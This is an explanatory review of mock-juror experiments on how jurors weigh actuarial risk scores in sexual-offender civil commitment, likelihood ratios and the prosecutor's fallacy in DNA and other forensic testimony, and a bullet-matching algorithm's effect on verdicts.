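According to *The Effect of Adjusted Actuarial Risk Assessment on Mock-Jurors' Decisions* (Scurich and Krauss, 2013), twenty states and the federal government allow the confinement of sexual offenders who are likely to offend again, known as *civil commitment*, and about three quarters of those states let juries decide. *‘He seems odd’* (2021), an experiment on civil commitment hearings, cites an estimate that 6,500 people are confined this way. The state must prove that the man has committed a sexual offence, that he has a mental abnormality or personality disorder, and that this makes him likely to offend again. Lawyers usually dispute the last point.

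States word the requirement differently, and "likely" has no fixed percentage. A juror who took it to mean more likely than not within five years, and relied only on the workbook, would commit nobody, because even a score of 10 has a rate below 50% in both tables. Over 20 years, the rate in the ordinary table passes 50% at a score of 8, and about 1.5% of men score 8 or higher. The state therefore often needs its expert's testimony to go beyond the score.

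### Expert opinion against the checklist

An expert can give a clinical opinion alongside the risk score or instead of it. Scurich and Krauss cite a 2009 meta-analysis of 45,398 offenders in 16 countries, which found that actuarial instruments such as the Static-99R predicted reoffending better than experts' unstructured judgement did. Jurors who prefer clinical opinion are therefore giving more weight to the weaker evidence.

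Krauss and Sales (2001), in *The Effects of Clinical and Scientific Expert Testimony on Juror Decision Making*, gave mock jurors testimony about whether a defendant in a death-penalty case would be dangerous in the future. Clinical opinion influenced the jurors more than actuarial testimony, even after adversary procedures, which opposing lawyers use to attack testimony. The study found little sign that one such procedure worked better than another. This counts against the Supreme Court's confidence in cross-examination in *Daubert*.

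Jurors' preference for clinical or actuarial testimony may depend on whether they are thinking analytically or intuitively. In *The effects of rational and experiential information processing of expert testimony*, Krauss, Lieberman and Olson (2004) used the same case materials and steered 163 mock jurors towards one kind of thinking or the other. The analytical group gave more weight to the actuarial testimony, and the intuitive group gave more to the clinical opinion.

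Other researchers did not find this preference. Guy and Edens (2003), in *Juror decision-making in a mock sexually violent predator trial*, gave 172 undergraduates a summary of a commitment case with experts for both sides. Depending on the version, the experts relied on clinical opinion, an actuarial instrument or ratings of psychopathy. Clinical opinion had little or no advantage over the actuarial score among men or women. The psychopathy version affected only women, who judged the man more severely when the prosecution's expert described him as a "high risk psychopath".

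The choice of participants may explain part of the disagreement. McCabe, Krauss and Lieberman (2010), in *Reality check*, gave the same mock hearing to 138 students and 240 people more representative of real juries. The representative group was more punitive and more open to clinical testimony. In McCabe and Krauss (2011), *The Effect of Acknowledging Mock Jurors' Feelings on Affective and Cognitive Biases*, only the representative jurors responded to the difference between clinical and actuarial testimony. The two experiments in that paper also tested a remedy for bias, in which the lawyer for the man facing commitment acknowledged the jurors' feelings and urged them to weigh the evidence carefully. This made 130 undergraduates more lenient, but not 300 people from a more representative pool. These results give reason to doubt the claim that student and community samples differ little, at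 least in commitment cases.

In a later experiment, published in 2012, Krauss and others showed people from a real jury pool an hour-long video of a commitment trial, and they too were influenced more by clinical opinion. But *'He seems odd'* points out that the expert in the video mentioned only that he had used two actuarial instruments and did not give the resulting estimates. The experiment therefore compares two styles of expert and cannot show how jurors respond to the percentages themselves.

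### When the expert overrules the score

Scurich and Krauss asked what happens when an expert gives a risk score and then adjusts it. Such adjustments are common in practice. In the published appeals they reviewed, experts almost always adjusted the score, and the adjustments were always upwards, though most commitment cases are never published. They also describe a study of 100 real assessments in which clinicians adjusted nearly a third of the scores, which made the predictions worse. Men whose risk the clinicians had raised tended to reoffend less than the others.

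In the experiment, 362 American adults recruited online read a summary based on a real Minnesota case. A man of 37 was finishing a ten-year sentence for molesting his three-year-old daughter and four-year-old stepdaughter, and he disputed only that he was likely to offend again. Each participant saw one of nine versions. The psychologist reported a low Static-99 result, a high one or none, and gave his own opinion that the risk was low or high, or gave no opinion. His opinion rested on the same ten facts as the score, and he gave no reasons when he disagreed with it. These are the percentages who voted to commit the man, with roughly 40 people in each version:

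| Psychologist's own opinion | No score | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 78% | 100% |
| Low risk | 76% | 59% | 88% |
| High risk | 87% | 85% | 92% |

When the risk score was low and the psychologist agreed with it, 59% of mock jurors voted to commit. When he overruled the low score and said the risk was high, 85% did, about four times the odds. When the score was high, 92% voted to commit if he agreed with it and 88% if he overruled it and called the risk low, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Scurich and Krauss conclude that only upward adjustments affect jurors.

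The table also allows a simpler reading, that whether an assessment was high or low mattered more than its source. In every version where participants heard "high" from either source, between 85% and 100% voted to commit, similar to the 89% among those who heard no assessment. Hearing "low" reduced the share only when neither source said "high." On this reading, the psychologist's opinion has no special power to raise perceived risk, since a high score cancelled his low opinion just as his high opinion cancelled a low score. With 40 people per version, though, each percentage could be off by 10 points or more, so neither reading is secure.

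Real experts usually give reasons for an adjustment, but Scurich and Krauss deliberately left them out to isolate the adjustment's effect. They call the results preliminary until someone replicates them.

### The same assessment, good or bad

After voting, the participants rated the assessment from 0 to 10 on ten questions, such as how accurate and how scientific it was. Scurich and Krauss combined the answers into one measure of its acceptability. The average was 8.47 when the Static-99 result was high and 6.43 when it was low, although the psychologist, his interviews and the ten Static-99 items were identical. Because participants were randomly assigned to see one result or the other, the result must have caused most or all of the gap.

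Scurich and Krauss then separated the participants by verdict. Those who had voted to commit found a "high" assessment very acceptable and a "low" one much less so. Those who had voted for release rated the two about equally. The researchers see this as evidence of *motivated reasoning*, in which people accept evidence that supports the conclusion they want and find fault with evidence that does not.

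This second step is weaker than the first. The experiment assigned the results at random, but participants chose their own verdicts, so a participant may have distrusted the low score first and voted to commit because of that. Only about 41 people in the comparison had voted for release, too few to detect a modest difference. The article reports a p-value below .001 for the difference among those who voted to commit, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to about .02.

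People can also doubt surprising evidence without wanting any particular outcome. Someone who has just walked through snow will suspect a thermometer that reads 25°C, and a participant who believes that nearly all such men reoffend will doubt a low score for the same reason. Scurich and Krauss mention a similar possibility in a footnote, though they regard it as a form of motivated reasoning. In either case, jurors' reactions to the score depend heavily on what they believe before the expert testifies.

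### What people believe about reoffending

In a 2014 article summarised in Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk*, Jorge Varela and colleagues contrasted the 75% to 80% of laypeople who believe that sexual offenders will reoffend with the measured rate of about 11.5%. As worded, these figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of laypeople and the second is a share of offenders. But people also give high estimates when asked to name a rate. The average guess was 74% in a 2007 survey by Levenson and colleagues and 66.3% among the 427 participants in *‘He seems odd’*. The measured rates compiled in *‘He seems odd’* range from 5% to 15%, mostly over periods of three to nine years.

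Measured rates understate reoffending because they count only new charges or convictions, and many victims never report an offence. But if the true rate were 74% and the measured one 11.5%, more than five in every six men who reoffended would have avoided a new charge. The length of follow-up matters less than one might expect. Helmus and colleagues cite research in which the 20-year rate was about twice the 5-year rate, and very few men reoffended after that.

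A low score can be almost useless to the defence if a juror overestimates how often offenders reoffend. Suppose an expert tells her that a man's risk is three quarters of the typical offender's. If she thinks 75% of offenders reoffend, she will put his risk at 56% and still consider him more likely than not to reoffend. With the measured rate of 11.5%, she would put it below 9%. For a high scorer with 2.91 times the typical risk, her belief gives an impossible 218%, so she can only conclude that he is certain to reoffend. The measured rate gives about 33%. The expert's statements are true in both cases, but she cannot use them without knowing the typical rate.

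### A category, a rate or a ratio

Varela and colleagues gave 211 people who had reported for jury duty a short tutorial on the Static-99R and a description of an offender who scored either 1 or 6. One group read that his risk was "low" or "high", depending on his score. Another read that 9.4% or 31.2% of men with his score were rearrested for a sexual offence within five years. The third read that the rate for men with his score was three quarters of the typical offender's, or 2.91 times as high.

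Participants who read the categories rated the man who scored 6 as clearly more dangerous than the man who scored 1. Those who read the rates judged the two men almost equally dangerous, even though one rate was more than three times the other. Whatever they read, 95% thought the man described to them would commit another sexual offence within five years. Participants who read about a low score were more likely to call the result unimportant and hard to understand.

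Mistaken beliefs about the typical rate explain only some of this. Nearly 80% of participants who read that the man's rate was three quarters of the typical one said that he was more likely than other offenders to reoffend. Wrong beliefs about the typical rate cannot produce that answer, because three quarters of any rate is lower than that rate. These participants either misunderstood the ratio or ignored it.

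Krauss, Cook and Klapatch found the same advantage for categories when they tested more levels of risk in *Risk assessment communication difficulties* (2018). Mock jurors heard one of four levels, given as a label or a number. Votes to commit rose with the level of risk only when the expert used labels. Even then, jurors did not distinguish well between the four levels and seemed to sort them into "low" and "high".

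In *Does the Format of the Message Affect What Is Heard?*, Batastini, Hoeffner and colleagues (2019) asked 103 former criminal jurors to assess a defendant whose chance of violent reoffending an expert had put at 17% within 7 years and 31% within 10. Jurors who heard these numbers gave the lowest ratings of risk, but the average estimate was between about 40% and 62% in every format.

A category helps jurors tell a dangerous man from a less dangerous one, while a number lowers their estimates but does little to help them tell the two apart. Neither leads jurors to give the score the right weight. Only 31.2% of the men who scored 6 were rearrested, so "high risk" may suggest much more danger than the evidence supports, but jurors who treat 9.4% and 31.2% alike have ignored a real difference. The state will prefer to call a man who scores 6 "high risk", and the defence will prefer to say that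 about 69 in 100 such men were not rearrested. Scurich and John found in 2011 that reporting a 24% chance of violence, rather than a 76% chance of no violence, changed decisions about confining a mentally ill person, though the two statements mean the same thing.

### Seeing the report itself

*'He seems odd'* replaced the expert with the kind of report he would write. Its 427 American participants, again recruited online, first read about John Smith, who had served five years for raping a woman he knew. In one version he had managed a bank for 20 years, and his neighbours thought him a nice guy. In the other he had been a janitor for two months, and they called him odd. Both versions gave him the same two convictions. The articles and interviews in the second version also included complaints from the victim and the public that his sentence was too short, though such complaints have no known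 connection with reoffending.

Before seeing any score, participants who read the favourable description put his risk at 40.9% on average, and those who read the unfavourable one put it at 55.1%. All then read that he had scored 2 on the Static-99R, with a list of the ten items, the label "medium risk" and a five-year rate of 7.0% to 8.8%. The averages fell to 23.2% and 27.9%, and the difference between them was small enough to be due to chance. The experimenters had predicted the gap would remain, since earlier mock jurors, and people who had served on real commitment juries, seemed to give actuarial evidence little weight.

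The score removed most of the effect of the irrelevant details, although some may have remained, since there was still a gap of nearly 5 points. It also lowered the average estimate from about 48% to 25.6%, a little more than halfway to the reported rate. The new average was still about three times the reported rate, and 63% of participants gave a figure above the reported rate. They may have been thinking of the rest of his life instead of the next five years, but that cannot explain much of the difference, because the 2021 workbook projects a rate of only 8.9% over 20 years for a score of 2.

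Some features of the experiment probably increased the score's influence. Participants had to type in Smith's score to show that they had read the report, then gave a second estimate minutes after the first, so they may have guessed that they were meant to change it. No opposing lawyer attacked the report, and nobody gave Smith a psychiatric diagnosis, which a real jury would hear about. The experimenters excluded 171 people who failed attention checks. Adding them back raised the average second estimate to 31.7%, and a real jury may well include a few inattentive people. The Static-99R is also easy to follow, and an opaque score without a list of ten items might have moved people less.

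An earlier experiment, published by Scurich and Krauss in 2014, had the opposite result. Participants put the risk at nearly 74% on average, and hearing an expert call it "moderate" on the Static-99R made no significant difference. They were given no percentage, and they already knew of the man's earlier convictions and a diagnosis of paedophilia. The two experiments differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. But people in the format experiments also gave lower estimates when they had a number, which suggests that the percentage explains part of the gap.

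### From the estimate to the vote

In another experiment by Batastini and colleagues, which Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* summarises, 155 former jurors heard a recording of an expert describing a defendant's risk of violence in one of six formats. They greatly overestimated the risk when the expert said only "medium risk" or listed only the treatment the defendant needed. When he gave a percentage, most stayed close to his figure, and a bar chart and an example from medicine did not bring their estimates any closer. But when they were asked about a period the expert had not mentioned, they overestimated the risk in every format. The format made little difference to their decisions about the sentence and release.

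Mock jurors may be voting on something other than risk. In Scurich and Krauss's 2013 experiment, 89% of those who heard no risk assessment voted to commit the man, knowing little more than his crimes. Scurich and Krauss cite work by Carlsmith and colleagues in which people were more willing to commit a man if they thought his punishment had been too light, some of them even when they knew he posed almost no risk. A juror who votes for that reason can believe a low risk score and still vote to commit.

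## Mock-juror experiments on the numbers that forensic software reports

DNA software reports a likelihood ratio, which is useful to a juror only if she combines it with her own starting odds. The percentage that comes with a risk score doesn't require this step. Psychologists have tested whether people can combine a likelihood ratio with their starting odds.

### Why the software reports a ratio

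In the simplest DNA case, one person left the stain and the laboratory recovers a complete profile. If the suspect left the stain, the suspect's profile is certain to match it. If a stranger did, the suspect's profile matches only by coincidence, and the probability of that is called the *random match probability*. When that probability is 1 in 1,000, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 1/1,000, or 1,000. The expert can report either number, since they carry the same information.

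This equivalence fails for mixed or degraded samples, where some of a contributor's markers may be missing and stray ones may appear. Older methods treated each person's genotype as either present or absent, so they could not allow for missing markers, according to the final report on DNA mixtures from NIST (2024), the US government's measurement agency. Probabilistic genotyping software instead weights each possible combination of genotypes. Suppose it finds that the observed profile had a 2% probability if the suspect contributed and a 0.002% probability if a stranger did. The ratio is again 1,000, but a random match probability can't express it, because the suspect's profile was no longer certain to appear. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025) point out in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* that most branches of forensic science face the same problem.

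The ratio also depends on which two hypotheses the analyst compares. In a NIST example with a mixture from two people, the ratio was over 4,000 when the analyst assumed that the victim was one of the two, and 8 when the alternative to the suspect was his brother instead of an unrelated stranger. The words used to describe a ratio vary too. A ratio of 5,500 is "strong" support on a scale that British and Irish laboratories recommend, and "moderate" support on the one that the US Department of Justice adopted in 2018.

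### The prosecutor's fallacy

The *prosecutor's fallacy* is reading a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to mean that the defendant is 1,000 times more likely to be the source than not. NIST's example is that a cow almost certainly has four legs, but this doesn't mean that a four-legged animal is almost certainly a cow.

For example, suppose that any of 50,000 men in a city could have left a stain, and the laboratory reports a likelihood ratio of 1,000 for one of them. A juror who commits the fallacy puts the odds that he left it at 1,000 to 1 and feels 99.9% sure. But about 50 of the other men would match equally well by coincidence, so without other evidence the odds are 1 to 50, a probability of about 2%.

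*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025) shows that the fallacy amounts to assuming even odds before the evidence. A juror who does start at even odds gets the right answer despite the faulty reasoning, which has made some experiments hard to interpret. When the other evidence is already strong, the fallacy favours the defence. A juror who starts at 10 to 1 and hears a likelihood ratio of 1,000 should reach 10,000 to 1, but the fallacy gives only 1,000 to 1.

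The correct statement and the mistaken one differ by only a few words. An expert may say that the results are a million times more likely *if* the DNA came from the defendant than *if* it came from a stranger. Without the "if", she may say that the DNA is a million times more likely to have come from him than from a stranger, which is the fallacy.

Judges make the mistake too. Ribeiro, Tangen and McKimmie (2020), in *Does DNA evidence in the form of a likelihood ratio affect perceivers’ sensitivity...*, recount the Australian case of *R v Keir*, in which police had found bone fragments in the backyard of a man whose wife was missing. An expert testified that the DNA result was 660,000 times more likely if the bones came from a child of the wife's parents than from a child of two random Australians. The trial judge told the jury that the odds were 660,000 to 1 that the bones were hers, and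 that the odds were the same that later reported sightings of her were false. An appeals court ordered a new trial in 2002.

Defence lawyers can commit a different fallacy by dismissing a match because other people would also match. In the city example, a lawyer could say that the DNA proves nothing because 50 other men fit, even though it has reduced the field from 50,000 men to about 50. A little more evidence against the defendant could now be enough.

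### The same number for DNA and for a shoeprint

Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, tested how 541 American adults recruited online responded to such numbers. Participants read about Brian Kelly, whom police suspected of a sexual assault in a woman's home. The main evidence was a sighting near the scene, but he did not fit the victim's first description and his alibi seemed credible. Participants first read that the forensic test was inconclusive, and 3.6% voted guilty. They then had to suppose that the test had worked, and that either DNA on the bathroom tap or a shoeprint on the waxed floor was consistent with Kelly.

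Each participant read the expert's statement of the strength of this evidence as a random match probability (1 in 100 or 1 in a million), a likelihood ratio (100 or a million), or words alone ("moderate" or "very strong" support).

Participants convicted Kelly 24.1% of the time when the evidence was DNA and 9.9% of the time when it was a shoeprint, although the expert used the same numbers and words for both. Stronger evidence led to more convictions only when the expert gave a random match probability. Stronger DNA evidence raised participants' estimates of the odds of guilt in every format, but stronger shoeprint evidence raised them only when the expert gave a random match probability. Participants who heard a likelihood ratio of a million for the shoeprint gave it an average effective ratio of 1.34, compared with 4.44 among those who heard 100, though this difference was not statistically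 significant. They may not have believed that a shoeprint could be such strong evidence.

How far people seemed to move also depended on how they had to answer. Some ticked one of 17 lines on a scale from "impossible" to "certain", with each line about ten times the odds of the one before. On average, the stronger evidence moved them up about two lines, as if the ratio were 100 instead of a million, and the weaker evidence moved them up one, as if it were 10 instead of 100. Others wrote their odds in a blank space, mostly in one- or two-digit numbers, and their median effective ratio was 1.5. Thompson and Newman think the scale measures belief better, but they concede that it may instead encourage exaggerated answers.

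Participants who changed their odds by less than the reported ratio were not necessarily wrong, because the expert admitted under cross-examination that his number covered only coincidence, not laboratory error or planted evidence. Thompson and Newman asked participants how likely each of the three was to incriminate an innocent man, and calculated how much weight their answers justified. Participants who marked their odds on the list of lines gave DNA close to the justified weight, but gave the shoeprint about 30 times less. However, the highest chance of error they could select was 1 in 10, so anyone who thought mistakes were more common would wrongly appear to have undervalued the evidence. Among those who wrote their odds in a blank, the median weight for both kinds of evidence was 1.5, when their answers justified about 98.

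The participants then judged whether several statements were correct interpretations of the testimony. Nearly two thirds accepted at least one that turned the expert's number into the odds that the trace was Kelly's. Nearly half accepted the defence fallacy, and many accepted both:

| Fallacies accepted | Participants | Voted guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor's only | 192 | 32.3% |
| Defence only | 97 | 3.1% |
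| Both | 152 | 5.3% |
| Neither | 66 | 15.2% |

The verdicts differ sharply, but the fallacies may not have caused them. Someone who already distrusted the evidence might agree with the defence statement for that reason. Participants also tended to accept statements worded like the testimony they had heard. After hearing a likelihood ratio, 91% accepted the version of the prosecutor's fallacy phrased in the same "times more likely" form, compared with 18% of those who heard only verbal descriptions. Two thirds of the people who accepted only the prosecutor's fallacy still acquitted Kelly, which would be strange if they believed that the odds against him were at least 100 to 1. Some had probably just recognised a familiar phrase. On average, participants rated their understanding of the evidence at 6 out of 7.

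### A large ratio against a good alibi

Ribeiro and colleagues suspected that a large likelihood ratio would overwhelm other evidence. They ran two experiments, with 591 and 584 people, nearly all living in England, and registered their predictions in advance. Participants read about a murder, DNA from under the victim's fingernails, and a suspect called B.M., loosely modelled on Brandon Mayfield. Mayfield is the Oregon lawyer whom the FBI wrongly linked to the 2004 Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint, though he had no record of ever travelling to Spain. In each experiment, half the participants read a likelihood ratio for the DNA, which was 5,500 in the first and 5,500,000 in the second. The other half read that the laboratory was still analysing the sample.

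B.M. had one of six alibis. In the weakest, he could not remember where he had been, then said he had gone for a walk. In the strongest, he was a groomsman at a wedding abroad, and border records and time-stamped photographs confirmed it. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the DNA was his, that he had committed the murder, and that the laboratory had made an error.

The ratio raised the ratings of guilt. The alibi had more effect on participants who had the ratio than on those who didn't, mostly because those with the ratio gave much lower ratings of guilt when B.M. had been abroad. They also rated a laboratory error as more likely, although Ribeiro and colleagues had predicted the opposite. This is sensible, since a match that contradicts border records is a reason to suspect a mix-up.

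Ratings of the DNA's source, guilt and error did not detectably differ between a ratio of 5,500 and one a thousand times larger. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that people are not sensitive to the ratio's value, and call this result troubling.

That conclusion is too strong. The 0 to 100 scale cannot show much difference between ratios this large. Someone who starts out thinking it 10% likely that the DNA was B.M.'s should reach 99.8% with the smaller ratio and more than 99.99% with the larger one. A juror may also reasonably think that the laboratory has a 1 in 100 chance of wrongly reporting a match. She should then treat a ratio of 5,500 as about 98 and one of 5,500,000 as about 100, because the chance of error limits how strong either can be. The comparison was also exploratory and used two separate experiments. People may still ignore the size of a ratio, but these numbers are a poor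 test of it.

### Does an explanation help?

Most experiments present the likelihood ratio without saying what it means, although a real expert could explain it in court. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, tested whether an explanation would help. Participants watched a video in which an expert who had compared voice recordings reported a ratio of 30 or 3,000. Some participants also heard the expert explain how to use such a ratio to update their odds. The experimenters also varied the case background so that some participants would start with higher odds than others.

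Each participant said whether the speaker was more likely to be the suspect or someone else, and how many times more likely, before and after the expert's conclusion. Dividing the final odds by the initial odds gives each person's effective likelihood ratio. For example, a participant who starts at odds of 1 to 20 and hears a likelihood ratio of 3,000 should end at 150 to 1. If she ends at 3,000 to 1 instead, she has committed the prosecutor's fallacy, and her effective ratio is 60,000.

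Most participants' effective ratios were lower than the ratio they heard. Those who heard 3,000 did tend to move further than those who heard 30, so the number had some influence. But almost nobody used it as the expert intended, with or without an explanation. Morrison and colleagues give these counts from the experiment, leaving out people whose answers fitted both correct reasoning and the fallacy because they had started at even odds:

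| | Heard the explanation | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Effective ratio equalled the reported ratio | 7 of 232 (3.0%) | 2 of 272 (0.7%) |
| Answer fitted the prosecutor's fallacy | 31 of 232 (13%) | 47 of 272 (17%) |

Both differences favour the explanation, but either could be due to chance. Thompson and colleagues say in their abstract that the results are not convincing evidence of better understanding. Even if the first difference is real, the explanation helped about one person in 40.

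The explanation may have been part of the problem. It used a ratio of 4 as its example instead of the 30 or 3,000 that participants had to apply. Its first example also started from even odds, the one case in which the fallacy gives the right answer, so it may have taught some viewers the mistake. Thompson and colleagues suggest using the ratio from the case and uneven starting odds.

Some participants may have understood the expert but not fully believed him. Those who rated the testimony more highly gave it more weight, and jurors are supposed to discount an expert they doubt. The test for correct use was also strict, since it required the effective ratio to equal the reported one. A juror who accepted the method but treated a reported ratio of 3,000 as 2,000 would fail.

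### What seventeen papers leave open

Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers in which laypeople, students or criminal-justice professionals received numerical likelihood ratios. They sorted the results by how each experiment defined understanding. *Sensitivity* means giving more weight to stronger evidence. *Orthodoxy* means using the ratio as the multiplication rule requires, so that the effective ratio is about the same as the reported one. *Coherence* means avoiding logical errors such as the prosecutor's fallacy. They found little useful evidence on two other criteria, *consistency* (giving equal weight to equally strong evidence) and *ability* (applying the principles to new problems).

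Mock jurors usually responded to differences in the reported likelihood ratio, but they almost never changed their beliefs by the amount it implied. When the reported ratio was a million, the median effective ratio, meaning the ratio implied by how much jurors did change their beliefs, was often below 10 in every format. In one experiment by Nance and Morris, the reported ratio was 25 and the median effective ratios were between 4.5 and 9.0. A chart that converted starting probabilities into final ones did not help, with medians between 4.1 and 5.4.

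Estimates of how common the prosecutor's fallacy is depend heavily on how researchers measure it. Between 2% and 17% of people gave answers consistent with the fallacy when they stated their own odds, but as many as 93% failed to spot the mistake when they judged written statements of it. Morrison and colleagues suspect that the second method mostly measures careless reading, and the fallacy may be less common than lawyers fear.

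The review also finds flaws in how most of the experiments measured belief. If people answer in whole percentages from 1 to 99, their odds can move at most from 1 to 99 up to 99 to 1. That is an effective ratio of 9,801, so nobody could give a ratio of a million its full weight. Some experiments measured the starting odds in one group and the final odds in another. Seven papers asked about guilt, though the ratio only concerned the source of the trace. In all 17 papers people answered alone, and in all but two they only read the testimony.

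Morrison and colleagues want participants to state open-ended odds, and advise against ready-made lists like the one Thompson and Newman preferred. Thompson co-wrote both papers. The review also proposes asking people, after the testimony, what odds they now believe and what the odds would be if they applied the expert's ratio. The second answer would show whether they understood the number, and the gap between the answers would show how much they trusted it.

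The review set out to find the best way for experts to present likelihood ratios and concludes that existing research does not answer this. No experiment has tested putting the ratio itself into words, such as "much more probable if the DNA is his than if it is a stranger's". The reviewers start from the premise that experts should use likelihood ratios. They still expect explanations to help, although the only experiment to test this properly, which three of them ran, found no convincing benefit.

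### Too little weight, too much weight, or no response

Jurors can err by giving strong evidence too little weight, giving weak evidence too much, or giving both the same weight. The experiments best support the first error. A juror who treats a reported ratio of a million as less than 10 must think that evidence like this would incriminate an innocent person more than one time in ten. This might be reasonable if the question is guilt and the DNA came from a door handle that many people touch, but it is hard to defend if the DNA came from under a murder victim's fingernails.

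People can describe the same behaviour as giving DNA too much weight. In a 2011 experiment by Scurich and John, which Ribeiro and colleagues summarise, participants in a weak case put the probability of guilt at 16% on average. After they learned of a DNA match with a random match probability of 1 in 200 million, the average rose to 61%, and the share who would convict rose from 3% to 26.8%. Ribeiro and colleagues think these participants may have been too easily convinced. But going from 16% to 61% multiplies the odds of guilt by only about 8, which is very little for a DNA profile that rare. The decision to convict looks reckless only to someone who thinks an error or an innocent explanation was quite likely.

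There is less evidence that people give weak forensic numbers too much weight. The clearest exceptions are people who start with low odds of guilt and commit the prosecutor's fallacy. More often, people give weak evidence too little weight, or even count it for the wrong side. In a 2014 experiment by Martire and others, 64% of participants lowered their odds of guilt after an expert said that a result gave "weak or limited" support to the prosecution. When the expert gave a number instead, 13% did. Describing weak evidence in words rather than numbers therefore favours the defence.

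Whether participants respond to the strength of the evidence seems to depend on which ratios researchers compare. Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen (2022), in *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence*, tested five ratios for a fingerprint. According to Morrison and colleagues, participants rated 5 and 55 about the same, and 550, 5,500 and 550,000 about the same, but the three higher ratios had more effect than the two lower ones. In another experiment, 450 had more effect than 4.5, but 495,000 had no more effect than 450. Morrison and colleagues propose that people sort ratios into "small" and "large", with the boundary somewhere between 100 and 450, but nobody has tested this directly.

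Doubts about the laboratory can explain why all large likelihood ratios look alike to jurors, but they do not easily explain why small ones do too. A juror who starts at 20% should reach about 56% with a ratio of 5 and 93% with a ratio of 55, unless she thinks laboratory errors are very common. Participants in the 2022 experiment were more sensitive to the strength of the evidence when they learned how often examiners had been right in tests. The comparison favoured the test results, though, because they ranged from 50% correct, which is no better than chance, to 99%, while even the smallest likelihood ratio was real evidence.

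If the boundary exists, a prosecutor gains little when better laboratory work raises a ratio from 5,500 to 5,500,000. The choice of hypotheses could matter much more, since that choice alone moved the ratio across the boundary in the mixture NIST describes.

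## Experiments on telling jurors that a machine reached the conclusion

Jurors who struggle with a number may pay more attention to its source, and many lawyers expect a machine's conclusion to carry extra weight for that reason. Runyon (2025), in *AI evidence in jury trials*, writes for Thomson Reuters that jurors are prone to treat AI outputs as factual. The Cyberjustice Laboratory in Montreal agrees that they often do, but adds that they may also dismiss the outputs.

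An experimenter can test the effect of telling jurors that a machine reached a conclusion by keeping the finding the same and varying only whether jurors are told it came from a person or a program. The source can be a good reason to give a finding more or less weight, since a program and a human examiner may report false matches at different rates. A juror who doesn't know those rates can rely only on her general opinion of machines and experts.

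### A bullet match with and without an algorithm

*Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (Rogers and Vanderplas, 2023) came close to this test with firearms evidence. The 569 participants, American adults recruited online, read testimony from the trial of Richard Cole for an attempted robbery at a convenience store. The only evidence against him was a comparison between a bullet from the store and a gun police had found in a car. Depending on the version, the firearms examiner testified that the gun had fired the bullet (an identification), that the comparison was inconclusive, or that the markings disagreed (an elimination).

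In some versions the examiner had also used a bullet-matching algorithm. Raised strips inside a gun barrel, called lands, leave bands of scratches on each bullet. The program takes a three-dimensional scan of each band, extracts a cross-section, trims its edges and smooths it into a profile of peaks and valleys. A random forest then scores how well each band on one bullet matches each band on the other, from 0 to 1. The bands come in a fixed order, so if two bullets match, their corresponding bands should score high together at one rotation. The program averages the scores at the best rotation. In the testimony, the average was 0.989 for the identification, 0.34 for the inconclusive comparison and 0.034 for the elimination.

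The algorithm always supported the examiner's conclusion, and one of its developers then testified about how it worked and what its limitations were. About half the participants also saw pictures, such as a fired bullet and, in the algorithm versions, the grid of scores. The three conclusions, each with or without the algorithm and with or without pictures, made 12 versions.

The examiner's conclusion largely determined the verdict. Participants convicted Cole 62% of the time after an identification, 7% after an inconclusive result and 5% after an elimination. The algorithm made little difference to participants' estimates of the probability that the gun had fired the shot or that Cole was guilty. Rogers and Vanderplas had worried that people would mistake the match score for a probability, reading 0.34 as a 34% chance that Cole was involved. They found no sign of this, as people who saw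 the scores gave estimates much like those of people who did not.

Neither the algorithm nor the pictures had a discernible effect on how credible participants found the examiner, or on how reliable and scientific they found the evidence. But participants found the algorithm harder to follow. Of the 259 people who read about both methods, 99 gave their understanding of the examiner's comparison the top rating, and 65 gave their understanding of the algorithm's comparison the top rating. Rogers and Vanderplas suggest that mathematical-sounding terms may discourage people from trying to understand. Participants rated their own understanding, so the gap may partly reflect confidence.

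The rating scales were a serious problem because an algorithm cannot raise the rating of an examiner whom people already find extremely reliable. Of the 569 participants, 508 rated the reliability of the examiner's comparison in the top two of seven categories, and 535 rated the examiner's credibility that high. Rogers and Vanderplas call this *scale compression* and compare it to an exam with an average mark of 95, which cannot separate the excellent students from the good ones.

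But reading about the algorithm could have lowered trust in the evidence, so the experiment is better evidence against a large loss of trust than against a gain. People who read about the algorithm were slightly more likely to call firearms evidence "moderately" reliable and slightly less likely to call it "extremely" reliable.

In the versions with an identification, the conviction rate could have risen or fallen, but only 107 people read testimony without the algorithm and 75 read testimony with it. With groups this small, the algorithm could have changed the conviction rate by 10 points without producing a statistically significant difference.

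The algorithm versions also added a second comparison and a second witness, so they changed more than the source of the finding. If participants thought that the algorithm worked and made different mistakes from the examiner, its agreement should have made them more confident. People who acquitted Cole despite an identification put the probability that the gun had fired the shot at 76% on average, so some of them could have become more confident. Perhaps participants gave the algorithm little weight, or assumed that it would repeat the examiner's mistakes because it examined the same scratches. A version in which the algorithm contradicted the examiner would have shown more clearly whether people believed the examiner or the algorithm.

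Rogers and Vanderplas propose making participants more doubtful, for example by cross-examining the examiner about error rates and having the judge explain reasonable doubt. They also note that participants may not have understood which side had called each witness, a mistake real jurors are less likely to make.

### Sophisticated equipment and experienced experts

Ceiling effects are less of a problem when participants doubt the prosecution's case. Palo Alto University's *Experience Trumps Science in Influencing Jurors* summarises a 2016 article by Jonathan Koehler, Michael Saks and others on an online experiment in which most participants voted to acquit, whichever version they read. Participants read about 700 words on either a sexual assault with bitemark evidence or an attempted murder with fingerprint evidence. The researchers varied how sophisticated the examiner's technology was,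 how much experience the examiner had, and whether anyone had scientifically tested the method.

The sophistication of the technology had no effect. People gave the evidence more weight when scientists had tested the method, but they did not convict more often. The examiner's experience affected how they viewed both the evidence and the defendant's guilt.

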